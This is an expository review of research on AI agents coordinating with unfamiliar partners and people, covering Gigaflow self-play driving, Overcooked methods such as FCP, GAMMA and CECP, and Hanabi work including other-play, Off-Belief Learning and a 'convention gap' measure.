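*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no recorded driving in training. Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on a map at once, all controlled by the same network. The simulated road users drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days.

The designers wrote the formal rules of the road into the reward. Agents earn reward for reaching their goal and keeping to their lane, and lose it for crashing, running a red light or stop sign, or driving jerkily. Each agent has its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously, many are willing to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Agents cannot observe each other's weights or goals, so each has to cope with all of these styles. After training, the designers choose the weights that produce the driving style they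 want.

The program also reflected the maps at random, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. An agent therefore can't do well by always keeping to one side, and presumably learns to work out the correct side from the lanes on the map. Other-play shuffles the labels of levers for a similar reason. But a map doesn't show how long local drivers wait before pushing into a queue. For unwritten habits like this, Gigaflow relies on the agent having encountered enough variety in training.

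The trained driver beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA. It had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes, and the researchers attributed all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. All three benchmarks used scripted traffic, although the paper's abstract describes some of the tests as taking place among human drivers. The other cars in nuPlan and Waymax used versions of IDM. In Waymax, they followed the paths of recorded drivers while the script controlled their speed.

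In another test, the agent drove for an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. The comparison favours the agent because the test used self-play. Unlike the other drivers a human meets, every other driver in the simulation ran the same network as the agent, with weights that put safety first.

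Scale alone does not explain Gigaflow's success with unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained agents in self-play for 100 billion steps without varying the reward weights. The agents caused almost no collisions with other self-play drivers but about ten times as many among IDM cars, and further training did not steadily reduce that number. The researchers credit Gigaflow's varied rewards with narrowing this gap, but designers must then decide how much variety to include.

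Even so, the self-play agent coped fairly well with unfamiliar drivers. In 1,000 difficult scenes, it scored 60 points among self-play drivers, 47 among IDM cars and 39 among replayed drivers. It still beat the rule-based and imitation planners in all eight kinds of traffic. A hybrid planner, which followed rules in routine situations and switched to the self-play agent when the rules produced no acceptable path, did better than the self-play agent alone in most kinds of traffic.

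### People who react to the car

None of these experiments put a live person in the traffic. A replayed driver moves like a person but can't respond, and an IDM driver responds only to the car ahead. A learned driver can respond more fully, but it learned its responses from recordings of people in other situations. The SMART drivers in nuPlan also use only the last second of movement. A person who has watched a car give way three times may start pushing in front of it, but a SMART driver would have no record of the first two times.

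Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real driving can truly show whether an agent is compatible with people. In a later study with Hunt and colleagues, they call it an open question how far results from replayed and IDM traffic carry over to the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about physical driving, since the agent would first have to be adapted to real sensors and vehicles. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality as a step between replays and the road.

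## Cooking with people in Overcooked

Live people are much easier to bring into a simulated kitchen than into simulated traffic. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook and each square of counter can hold only one item at a time.

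In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a narrow corridor loops around a long central counter, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. Either cook can make soup alone by carrying every onion around the loop. The two cooks are faster if one puts onions on the counter and the other picks them up from the far side and fills the pots.

The rules don't assign the jobs of fetching and cooking. If both cooks fetch, onions pile up on the counter, and if both wait by the pots, nothing gets cooked. Cooks who walk round the loop also need to agree on a direction. Both directions work equally well, but if the cooks choose opposite ones, they meet head-on and one has to back up. If each waits for the other to yield, they stay stuck.

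These are conventions like those in the lever game, but here the cooks can watch each other and change their minds. A mismatch usually slows the cooks down, and a good partner can often make up for it. This makes the game more realistic, but a high score may come from one cook doing most of the work.

### From self-play to a crowd of partners

Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents played well with copies of themselves but badly with people. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained networks to imitate them. They then trained a new agent with one imitator as its partner, and used another imitator, trained on separate recordings, to stand in for people in tests. The agent trained with an imitator worked better with people than the self-play agents did. The public dataset has only 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen.

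*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), a method that needs no recordings of people playing. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed so that they could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it reached about half its final score, and at the end, which gave 96 partners ranging from useless to expert. A new agent then trained with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

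The researchers tested the result with three groups of partners that it had not met in training. The table gives the average number of soups per game, with and without the less skilled partners in training:

| Test partners | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 60 self-play agents of varied skill and design | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

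An agent trained only with experts has had no practice working around a partner who blocks its way. The number of training partners mattered less, and adding more helped up to a point, as in the lever game. When paired with the human proxy, agents delivered 8.4 soups if their training population was built from 4 self-play agents, 10.6 if it was built from 32, and 10.8 if it was built from 128.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, with an imitator, or in a group that learned together. People also preferred the FCP agent to all of these, though its lead over the agent trained with an imitator was narrow. In kitchens with two pots, it divided its work between them almost evenly, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Participants complained about partners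 that stayed stuck until the participant moved out of the way. One participant moved more slowly than the agents, and so preferred partners that would accept tomatoes and plates from them.

Chance differences between training runs may produce too few conventions, so later methods create variety deliberately. *Maximum Entropy Population* (MEP) rewards a group of partners for varied actions. *CoMeDi* looks for partners that score badly with one another, but discourages them from sabotaging the game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes away points when a partner comes near certain situations, which forces it to find another way to do the task.

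They tested this in a game where four agents must each reach a different goal, and the four goals can be divided among them in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with partners from the same training run and 77 with agents from other runs. FCP raised the second score to only 236, while state blocking raised it to 957. A population that relies on random seeds can therefore miss many conventions, although a game with 24 equally good solutions is an unusually difficult test of that approach.

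### Generated partners

People's habits vary more smoothly than a fixed population of 96 partners can capture. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed GAMMA, which trains a model to generate new partners. The model can learn from games between artificial agents, from recordings of people, or from both.

GAMMA uses a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a recording $\tau$ of a cook's play into 16 numbers, written $z$, that summarise the cook's style. The decoder uses $z$ and the cook's experience so far to predict the next action. Training reduces

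$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right).$$

The first term is large when the decoder gives a low probability $p$ to the action $a_t$ that the cook took. The second term keeps the distribution $q$ of the encoder's summaries close to a standard normal distribution. A random draw from that normal distribution should therefore decode into a plausible cook, possibly one whose style falls between those of two recorded cooks.

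For each training game, the program draws a new $z$, and the decoder plays the corresponding cook. The cooperating agent is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it learns to work with the generated cooks rather than imitate them. In a version called *human-adaptive* sampling, the researchers encode a small set of human recordings and draw $z$ from around the average encoding, which concentrates training on cooks who resemble people.

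Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen that also offered tomato soup, where a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. These are the average scores for six of them:

| Agent | Counter Circuit | Kitchen with two soups |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA, from FCP's partners | 58 | 65 |
| MEP | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA, from MEP's partners | 81 | 88 |
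| Trained with an imitator of people | 54 | 85 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | 91 | 93 |

GAMMA helped most where training with the original partners had prepared the agent badly. Its gain over MEP in Counter Circuit could be due to chance, and so could the human-adaptive agent's lead over the agent trained with an imitator in the harder kitchen. The paper's text gives the human-adaptive agent leads of 60% and 43% over the best earlier methods in the two kitchens, but the leads calculated from its reported scores are only 20% and 9%.

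The cooks a generator produces also depend on the examples it learns from. CoMeDi's partners for the harder kitchen never learned to use tomatoes. The agent that trained with cooks generated from those partners never learned to either, and it scored 35.

In both kitchens, FCP did worse than the agent trained with an imitator, the reverse of the 2021 result. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues built FCP's population from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. Versions of the same method can differ in many such choices, which can change how it ranks.

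*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses a similar generator during play as well. It sorts the values of $z$ into clusters, each representing a strategy, and trains an agent that receives the partner's cluster as an input. With a new partner, the program compares each cluster's predictions with the partner's moves and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well. It always leaves some weight on the others so that it can adapt when a person changes strategy mid-game.

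### More varied kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their method, CEC, uses ordinary self-play, but almost every game takes place in a new kitchen. The program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else, and places onions, dishes, pots and serving hatches at random. It makes sure the cooks can still make soup, and it sometimes rotates the whole kitchen. The procedure can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens.

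Training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners as well. In a game built by Jha and colleagues, two agents in a small grid must enter different green squares. If the squares never move, agents trained by self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from a run that settled on the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every time, fixed directions stop working, and each agent has to take account of where the squares and the other agent are. On a layout they had never seen, CEC agents earned 0.93 of the maximum reward with partners from other runs, compared with 0.955 for a player that responded perfectly.

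Training in varied kitchens also exposes an agent to more situations. Gessler and colleagues had found that a lack of such exposure was a large part of the problem in Overcooked. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing. In the five standard kitchens, CEC agents from different runs scored higher together than agents that had trained there, even though the researchers had left those kitchens out of CEC's training.

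The results with people were less clear. Eighty people played in Counter Circuit or in Coordination Ring, another looped kitchen. CEC beat FCP but scored below *E3T*, a self-play method in which the training partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. But people rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and they collided with CEC less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's readiness to step aside and follow a person's plan lowers the score when the plan is poor. E3T also had the advantage of having trained in the kitchens used for the test.

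### Varying kitchens and partners together

Combining both kinds of variety failed at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's randomly acting partners to CEC, CEC's cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the extra noise required larger networks and longer training.

A method published in November 2026, *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP), solved much of this problem. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, split the training into two stages:

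1. The program trains several agents separately, each by self-play across many generated kitchens. It saves each one early, midway and late in training. Six agents at three levels of skill give 18 partners, and two more agents are kept for testing.
2. A new agent trains with these partners, again across many kitchens. The partners no longer change.

The agent in the second stage has an additional task. At every step it must predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. The agent's recurrent network keeps a memory $z$ of the game so far. One part of the network uses $z$ to choose an action, and another uses $z$ and that action to predict the next state. Training maximises

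$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m,p}\left[S(\pi,p;m)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the score of agent $\pi$ with partner $p$ in kitchen $m$, and $P$ is the probability that the agent gave to the state $s_{t+1}$ that followed. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily wrong predictions are penalized. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot, holding an onion. To predict the next state, the agent has to guess whether the partner will put the onion in and know that this would add one onion to the pot. The prediction task therefore encourages the network to learn about both partners and kitchens, without anyone labelling the partners.

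A smaller game shows what each kind of variety contributes. Two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved to new places. CEC handled new places but did worse with new partners, so its agents had still formed conventions despite the varied environments. When both the places and the partners were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

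In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, and again the highest average score with human proxies. It also beat CEC in 100 newly generated kitchens. CECP never trained in the standard kitchens, whereas the single-kitchen methods trained in each of them separately. However, the generator reuses the walls of those five kitchens, so the new kitchens have familiar room shapes with the equipment in different places.

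The human study had 73 participants, each assigned to the Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring layout. They played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. After each game, participants rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. They rated CECP highest for adapting to them and lowest for frustrating them and getting in their way.

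This is good evidence that training with varied partners adds to the benefit of training in varied kitchens. It doesn't show that CECP works best with people, because the human study included neither E3T, which had outscored CEC with people, nor GAMMA, which had outscored FCP, MEP and CoMeDi.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned about its partners. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task. With the task, the agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and a simple classifier could use $z$ to identify whether an artificial partner came from early, middle or late in training. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, those it placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the classifier's groups matched reported experience only loosely.

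The agent acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while one pot has two onions and a nearer pot has one. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot and leave the rest to the partner. With a weak partner, it tends to fill the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

That is adaptation to a partner's skill, which is different from fitting in with a convention. The training partners did follow different conventions, with some setting off clockwise and others anticlockwise in the same corner of Coordination Ring. But Zhang and colleagues write that $z$ captures a partner's general skill rather than the details of what it intends to do. Some of CECP's advantage with people may therefore come from judging how much help they need.

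### Do artificial partners predict results with people?

Researchers often test agents with artificial partners to decide which ones should play with people, as the 2021 study openly did. The rejected agents don't go on to play with people, so nobody finds out whether they would have done well.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE with both human proxies and people. Like FCP and MEP, HSP and COLE train an agent with a varied population. The tests used Counter Circuit and *Forced Coordination*, in which a wall separates the cooks, so one has to pass every ingredient and dish to the other. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 160 points with human proxies, MEP 140, and COLE and FCP 100 each. With people, COLE scored 76, MEP 50, HSP 41 and FCP 23, so HSP fell from first place to third.

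Here are the leading methods in each study that used both kinds of test:

| Study | Artificial partners | Best with them | Best with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* | Three unseen groups | FCP | FCP |
| Jha and colleagues | Cross-play | CEC, with extra practice in the test kitchen | E3T |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cross-play and proxies | CECP | CECP |
| Biswas and colleagues, Counter Circuit | Proxies | HSP | COLE |
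| Biswas and colleagues, Forced Coordination | Proxies | COLE | HSP |

Liang and colleagues also found that results with a human proxy differed from results with people. In Counter Circuit, human-adaptive GAMMA ended up no better with the proxy than the agent trained with an imitator, but with people it led 91 to 54. They explain that an agent trained with one imitator learns to exploit that imitator's quirks. The proxy used for testing is the same kind of imitator, made from recordings of the same kitchen, so it may share many of those quirks.

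Artificial partners seem better at identifying weak methods than at ranking good ones. In both of Biswas and colleagues' kitchens, FCP came last or tied for last when paired with proxies, and last when paired with people. Changes in the order of the top methods are harder to interpret, because their main human study had only 31 participants. HSP's lead over COLE in Forced Coordination was 61 points to 57, which could easily be chance. Jha and colleagues averaged cross-play over five kitchens but tested people in two. The human proxies for Hanabi learned from far more games, so they may not share the weaknesses of these small imitators.

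### High scores without much teamwork

Biswas and colleagues also questioned the score. In Counter Circuit, a person can make up for an unhelpful agent by working alone, so the researchers devised a measure of how much the two cooks depend on each other.

The measure describes every action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and its *effects*. An interdependence occurs when one cook's action provides what a later action by the other cook needs:

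$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}),\qquad i\neq j.$$

Here $\text{add}$ is the set of facts that cook $j$'s action makes true at step $t$, and $\text{pre}$ is the set of preconditions for cook $i$'s action $k$ steps later. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the pair of actions counts. The pair is *constructive* only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks did not just pass it back and forth.

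In the first test, the agents played Counter Circuit with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE scored 36 points but averaged 0.60 constructive handovers per game, compared with the 4.4 it would have averaged by following the cook's plan. It ignored 89% of the cook's offers. MEP scored 43 points and ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored every offer and delivered no soup.

The results with people were similar:

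| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score correlated strongly with constructive handovers in Forced Coordination (0.81) but weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that score is a reasonable measure of cooperation only where the task requires cooperation.

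The strong correlation is less informative than it looks, because in Forced Coordination the number of handovers largely reflects the number of soups. Each soup needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which takes four handovers. At 20 points a soup, COLE's 57 points correspond to 2.85 soups and 11.4 handovers, exactly the number measured.

Counting constructive handovers is more useful in Counter Circuit, where teams made less than one per soup. A low count there is not always a failure, because two cooks can work well by circling in the same direction and staying out of each other's way. The measure also leaves out giving way, which is what people liked about CEC. But an agent that ignores 70% to 98% of the items a person offers it is not fitting in with that person's plan, even if the team scores well.

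Training could improve this. The researchers gave FCP, MEP and HSP an added reward for constructive handovers. The number of handovers rose steadily during training, and task scores stayed about the same. They describe these experiments as preliminary and did not test the new agents with people.

### Partners with human limits

Most cross-play tests pair agents trained with the same method, but *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) paired agents trained with different methods. It used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

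The training partners have human-like limits. Each reacts with an average delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds, then needs a short pause before starting another action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The limits vary between partners, and the researchers took them from studies of human perception and movement rather than from recordings of players.

In a pilot with 20 people, players pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 for the constrained partners and 6.1 for unconstrained agents. The constrained partners were closer to people than the unconstrained agents were on 15 of 22 measures of play, but further away on some others, such as how often they left the controls alone.

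The researchers then trained agents for the main engine with four kinds of partner and tested each agent with new partners of all four kinds:

| Training partners | Score with the same kind | Score with other kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 267 | +63 |
| Population of trained agents | 278 | 243 | −35 |
| FCP population of varied skill | 280 | 233 | −48 |
| One partner trained alongside | 243 | 223 | −20 |

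The two agents trained with ordinary populations scored lower with partners made in a different way, though the fall in the last row could be chance. Simmons and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gain in the first row, because the constrained partners were the hardest for every agent. The agent trained with them therefore started from the lowest score.

The same problem inflates the losses, because "other kinds" includes the constrained partners for every agent except the one that trained with them. Without those partners, the loss shrinks from 35 points to about 10 for the agent trained with a population of trained agents, and from 48 to about 22 for FCP. Across all four kinds of partner, the first three agents averaged 251, 252 and 244, so training with human-like limits did no harm overall but brought no clear advantage.

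That ranking could still change with human partners, who react late and overlook things. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study in which 100 people will play 20 games with each of the four kinds of agent, partly to test whether cross-play predicts how the agents rank with people. When they published the paper in October 2026, the study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place.

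## Reading hints in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players depend on each other for information they cannot see, whereas cooks in Overcooked can usually see what their partner is doing. Hanabi's rules allow only a few fixed messages. Each hint has a literal meaning that every player knows, unlike the symbols in the speaker–listener game, which meant nothing until the players gave them a meaning. Players then add other meanings by convention, and a stranger may not share those.

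The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own. The team tries to build one pile for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player has three options:

- Play a card. If it is the next card its pile needs, the team scores a point. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
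- Discard a card, which earns back a hint token.
- Spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to name a colour or a number and point to every card in the partner's hand that matches.

The highest possible score is 25. Under the usual rules a team that loses its third life scores 0, though some researchers let it keep its points.

### More than the hint says

A player who learns that a card is green knows its colour but not its number. But if partners only name a card's colour when the card can be played, "green" also means "play this", as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Off-Belief Learning*. Hints are scarce: a team that plays all 25 cards can give at most about 30, while naming the colour and number of each card separately would take 50. Pointing to several cards with one hint reduces the number needed, and conventions reduce it further.

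Conventions can also build on one another. Once both players expect a hinted card to be played immediately, a player can hold it back to signal that something else is more urgent.

Agents trained by self-play invent their own conventions, which rarely match those of other agents. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, found that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired. In the 2020 study that introduced other-play, Hu and colleagues described one such pair in which one agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took that hint as an instruction to play its second card.

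### Other-play with people

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but the numbers are not, because every pile starts at 1. Other-play therefore shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, so that agents can't give any single colour a secret meaning. They can still learn some arbitrary signals. For example, one agent that Hu and colleagues trained used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

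The researchers then recruited 20 board game club members who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams kept their points if they lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15, worse on 3 and equally well on 2.

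Such a large difference was hard to predict from the cross-play scores. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, and other-play agents of the same general design had averaged about 22 with one another.

### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (OBL) limits how much an agent can read into its partner's past actions. It trains agents in levels, and a level-1 agent interprets all past actions as if the players had chosen them at random. When a partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns the card's color but infers nothing more about the card from the choice of hint. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects both players to play the rest of the game as well as they can with this literal understanding.

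If $\pi_0$ is the policy used to interpret the past and $\pi_1$ is the policy the agent is learning, the value of a situation is

$$\text{value}(h)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid h,\pi_0)\,S(g,\pi_1).$$

Here $h$ is everything the player has seen and done, and the sum runs over every complete history $g$ of the game, including the hidden cards. $P(g\mid h,\pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ up to this point. $S(g,\pi_1)$ is the expected score from then on if everyone follows $\pi_1$. In training, a second network learns to guess the player's hidden hand, assuming past actions came from $\pi_0$. The program draws a hand from these guesses and simulates the next moves to estimate how good an action is.

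Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and score 1 point. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code, so they score 10 with about half of the partners from other runs and −10 with the rest. A level-1 Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would use it in the same way for either pet. Alice therefore gives up 5 points to show him the pet, and they score 5 with every partner.

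Level-k reasoning fails here, as it did in the lever game. Its level-1 Alice expects Bob to guess at random even after he has seen the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point. OBL treats the past and future separately, so its level-1 agent assumes that past actions were random but that future actions won't be.

A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 agent had taken them, and so on. Since level-1 agents tend to share useful facts, a level-2 agent can infer more from a hint than its literal content. If its partner passes up an action that looked good, it can also infer that the partner probably saw a reason not to take it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution, given the level below, so separate training runs should arrive at almost the same policy. These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi:

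| Agent | With its training partner | With agents from other runs | With a human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents came from the earlier study and used different networks, so the first row is only roughly comparable. The human proxy imitated players on a general board game website.

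Level 1 scores almost 21 points without relying on conventions, so the conventions of the best-matched agents add only about 3 points. More than 60% of the cards it plays have a known colour and number. Most of the others have a known number and would be safe to play whatever their colour.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that working out new conventions with a partner during a game is an important part of human coordination, and that OBL agents do not do it.

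### Which partner people preferred

Scores do not measure whether people want to play with an agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned other-play agent and with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, without telling them which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, participants found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

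SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, which may explain part of its appeal. The other-play agent had never practised with people and used its own signals. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment with 241 people in which OBL agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. People's complaints in 2021 may therefore have been more about the other-play agent's habits than about learned partners in general.

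### The convention gap

A falling score shows that two partners have misunderstood each other, but not which hints they misread. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look at individual plays instead. Whenever a player plays a card, they calculate how likely it was to fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that did fail:

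$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

$N$ is the number of plays, $\hat p_i$ is the literal probability that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose five plays had failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one failed. The average predicted failure rate was 40% and the actual rate was 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

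The probability comes from counting the cards that are still possible. In an example from the paper, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 can be played. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discards. That leaves these copies unseen:

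| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 (playable) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 (playable) | 1 |

Three of the eight remaining copies can be played, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. The player drew the other cards in their hand after the hints, so those cards don't affect this probability. When hints do restrict the other cards, the program counts every possible combination of cards in the hand.

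Over many games, the gap is zero if three conditions hold:

1. The deck is shuffled fairly.
2. The partner's choices reveal nothing about the player's cards beyond their literal content.
3. The player uses only the cards in view and the record of the game.

Under these conditions, every deck arrangement that fits the record is equally likely, as the calculation assumes. In simulations designed to meet all three, the gap was −0.01 points over about 2 million plays.

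Even a partner who picks legal hints at random breaks the second condition. A hint has to match at least one card, so a hand with only two colours allows fewer hints than a hand with five. A random partner is therefore more likely to choose each legal hint for the two-colour hand, so the hint reveals a little about how varied the hand is. In simulations, such partners produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

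If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap other than zero shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not that the two shared a convention. Even without a convention, a partner who tends to point to playable cards produces a positive gap, because the hinted cards succeed more often than the literal calculation predicts.

### Human pairs, mixed pairs and scripted pairs

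Fukushima and colleagues applied this measure to three sets of two-player games. The human pairs came from 425 games on hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players. The mixed pairs came from an earlier experiment in which 228 people played with one of three scripted partners. They also simulated 4,900 games between seven rule-based agents.

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
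|---|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with scripted partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents mostly avoided risk. In 82% of their plays, the literal information guaranteed success, so the gap was zero regardless of what the partner's hints might have meant. Four of the seven agents made only guaranteed plays. Among plays that could have failed, the gap was +45.2 points for human pairs, +25.2 for people with scripted partners and −3.5 for the rule-based agents. The negative figure is due to one agent that often made risky plays that failed.

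The difference between the first two rows may come partly from shared conventions, not only from the partners. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches a set of conventions, while the researchers in the earlier experiment could not assume that participants had any such shared training.

Most of the gap in human pairs came from plays of cards that exactly one hint had pointed to. The literal failure probability of these plays averaged 41%, but only 5.5% failed. People also played a few cards that no hint had pointed to. Of these plays, 22% failed with human partners, compared with a predicted 69%, and 84% failed with scripted partners, compared with a predicted 72%. If a partner usually points to playable cards, the cards they haven't pointed to are less likely to be playable, which could explain why the plays with scripted partners failed more often than the literal calculation predicted.

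The researchers also checked what would have happened if human pairs had played the card with the lowest literal risk. On average, these cards had a predicted failure rate of 27.1%, compared with 31.4% for the cards people chose. Yet they would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the cards people played. Players were evidently using something beyond the literal information. They may have used the timing of hints, since they tended to play cards their partner had recently pointed to, but the records can't rule out other sources, such as chat between players.

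### The same people with different scripted partners

The three scripted partners in the earlier experiment gave different kinds of hint. One, called Outer, gave informative hints but did not consider what the person would do with them. Intentional chose each hint for the action it was meant to prompt. Full did the same and also read the person's hints as signals to play or discard. These are the results for the people's own plays:

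| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap | Failures when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three partners but had much less success with Outer. Of the cards Outer pointed to, 44% could be played, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional, so a person who took Outer's hints as invitations to play would often have been wrong. Outer was the hardest partner to interpret even though its hints conveyed the most literal information, ruling out the largest share of possibilities across the hand.

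Differences between participants do not explain this result. The experiment assigned a partner at random for each game, and many people played with more than one. Of the 64 people who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional. Two participants made over half of the human plays, but the contrast with Outer remained without their plays.

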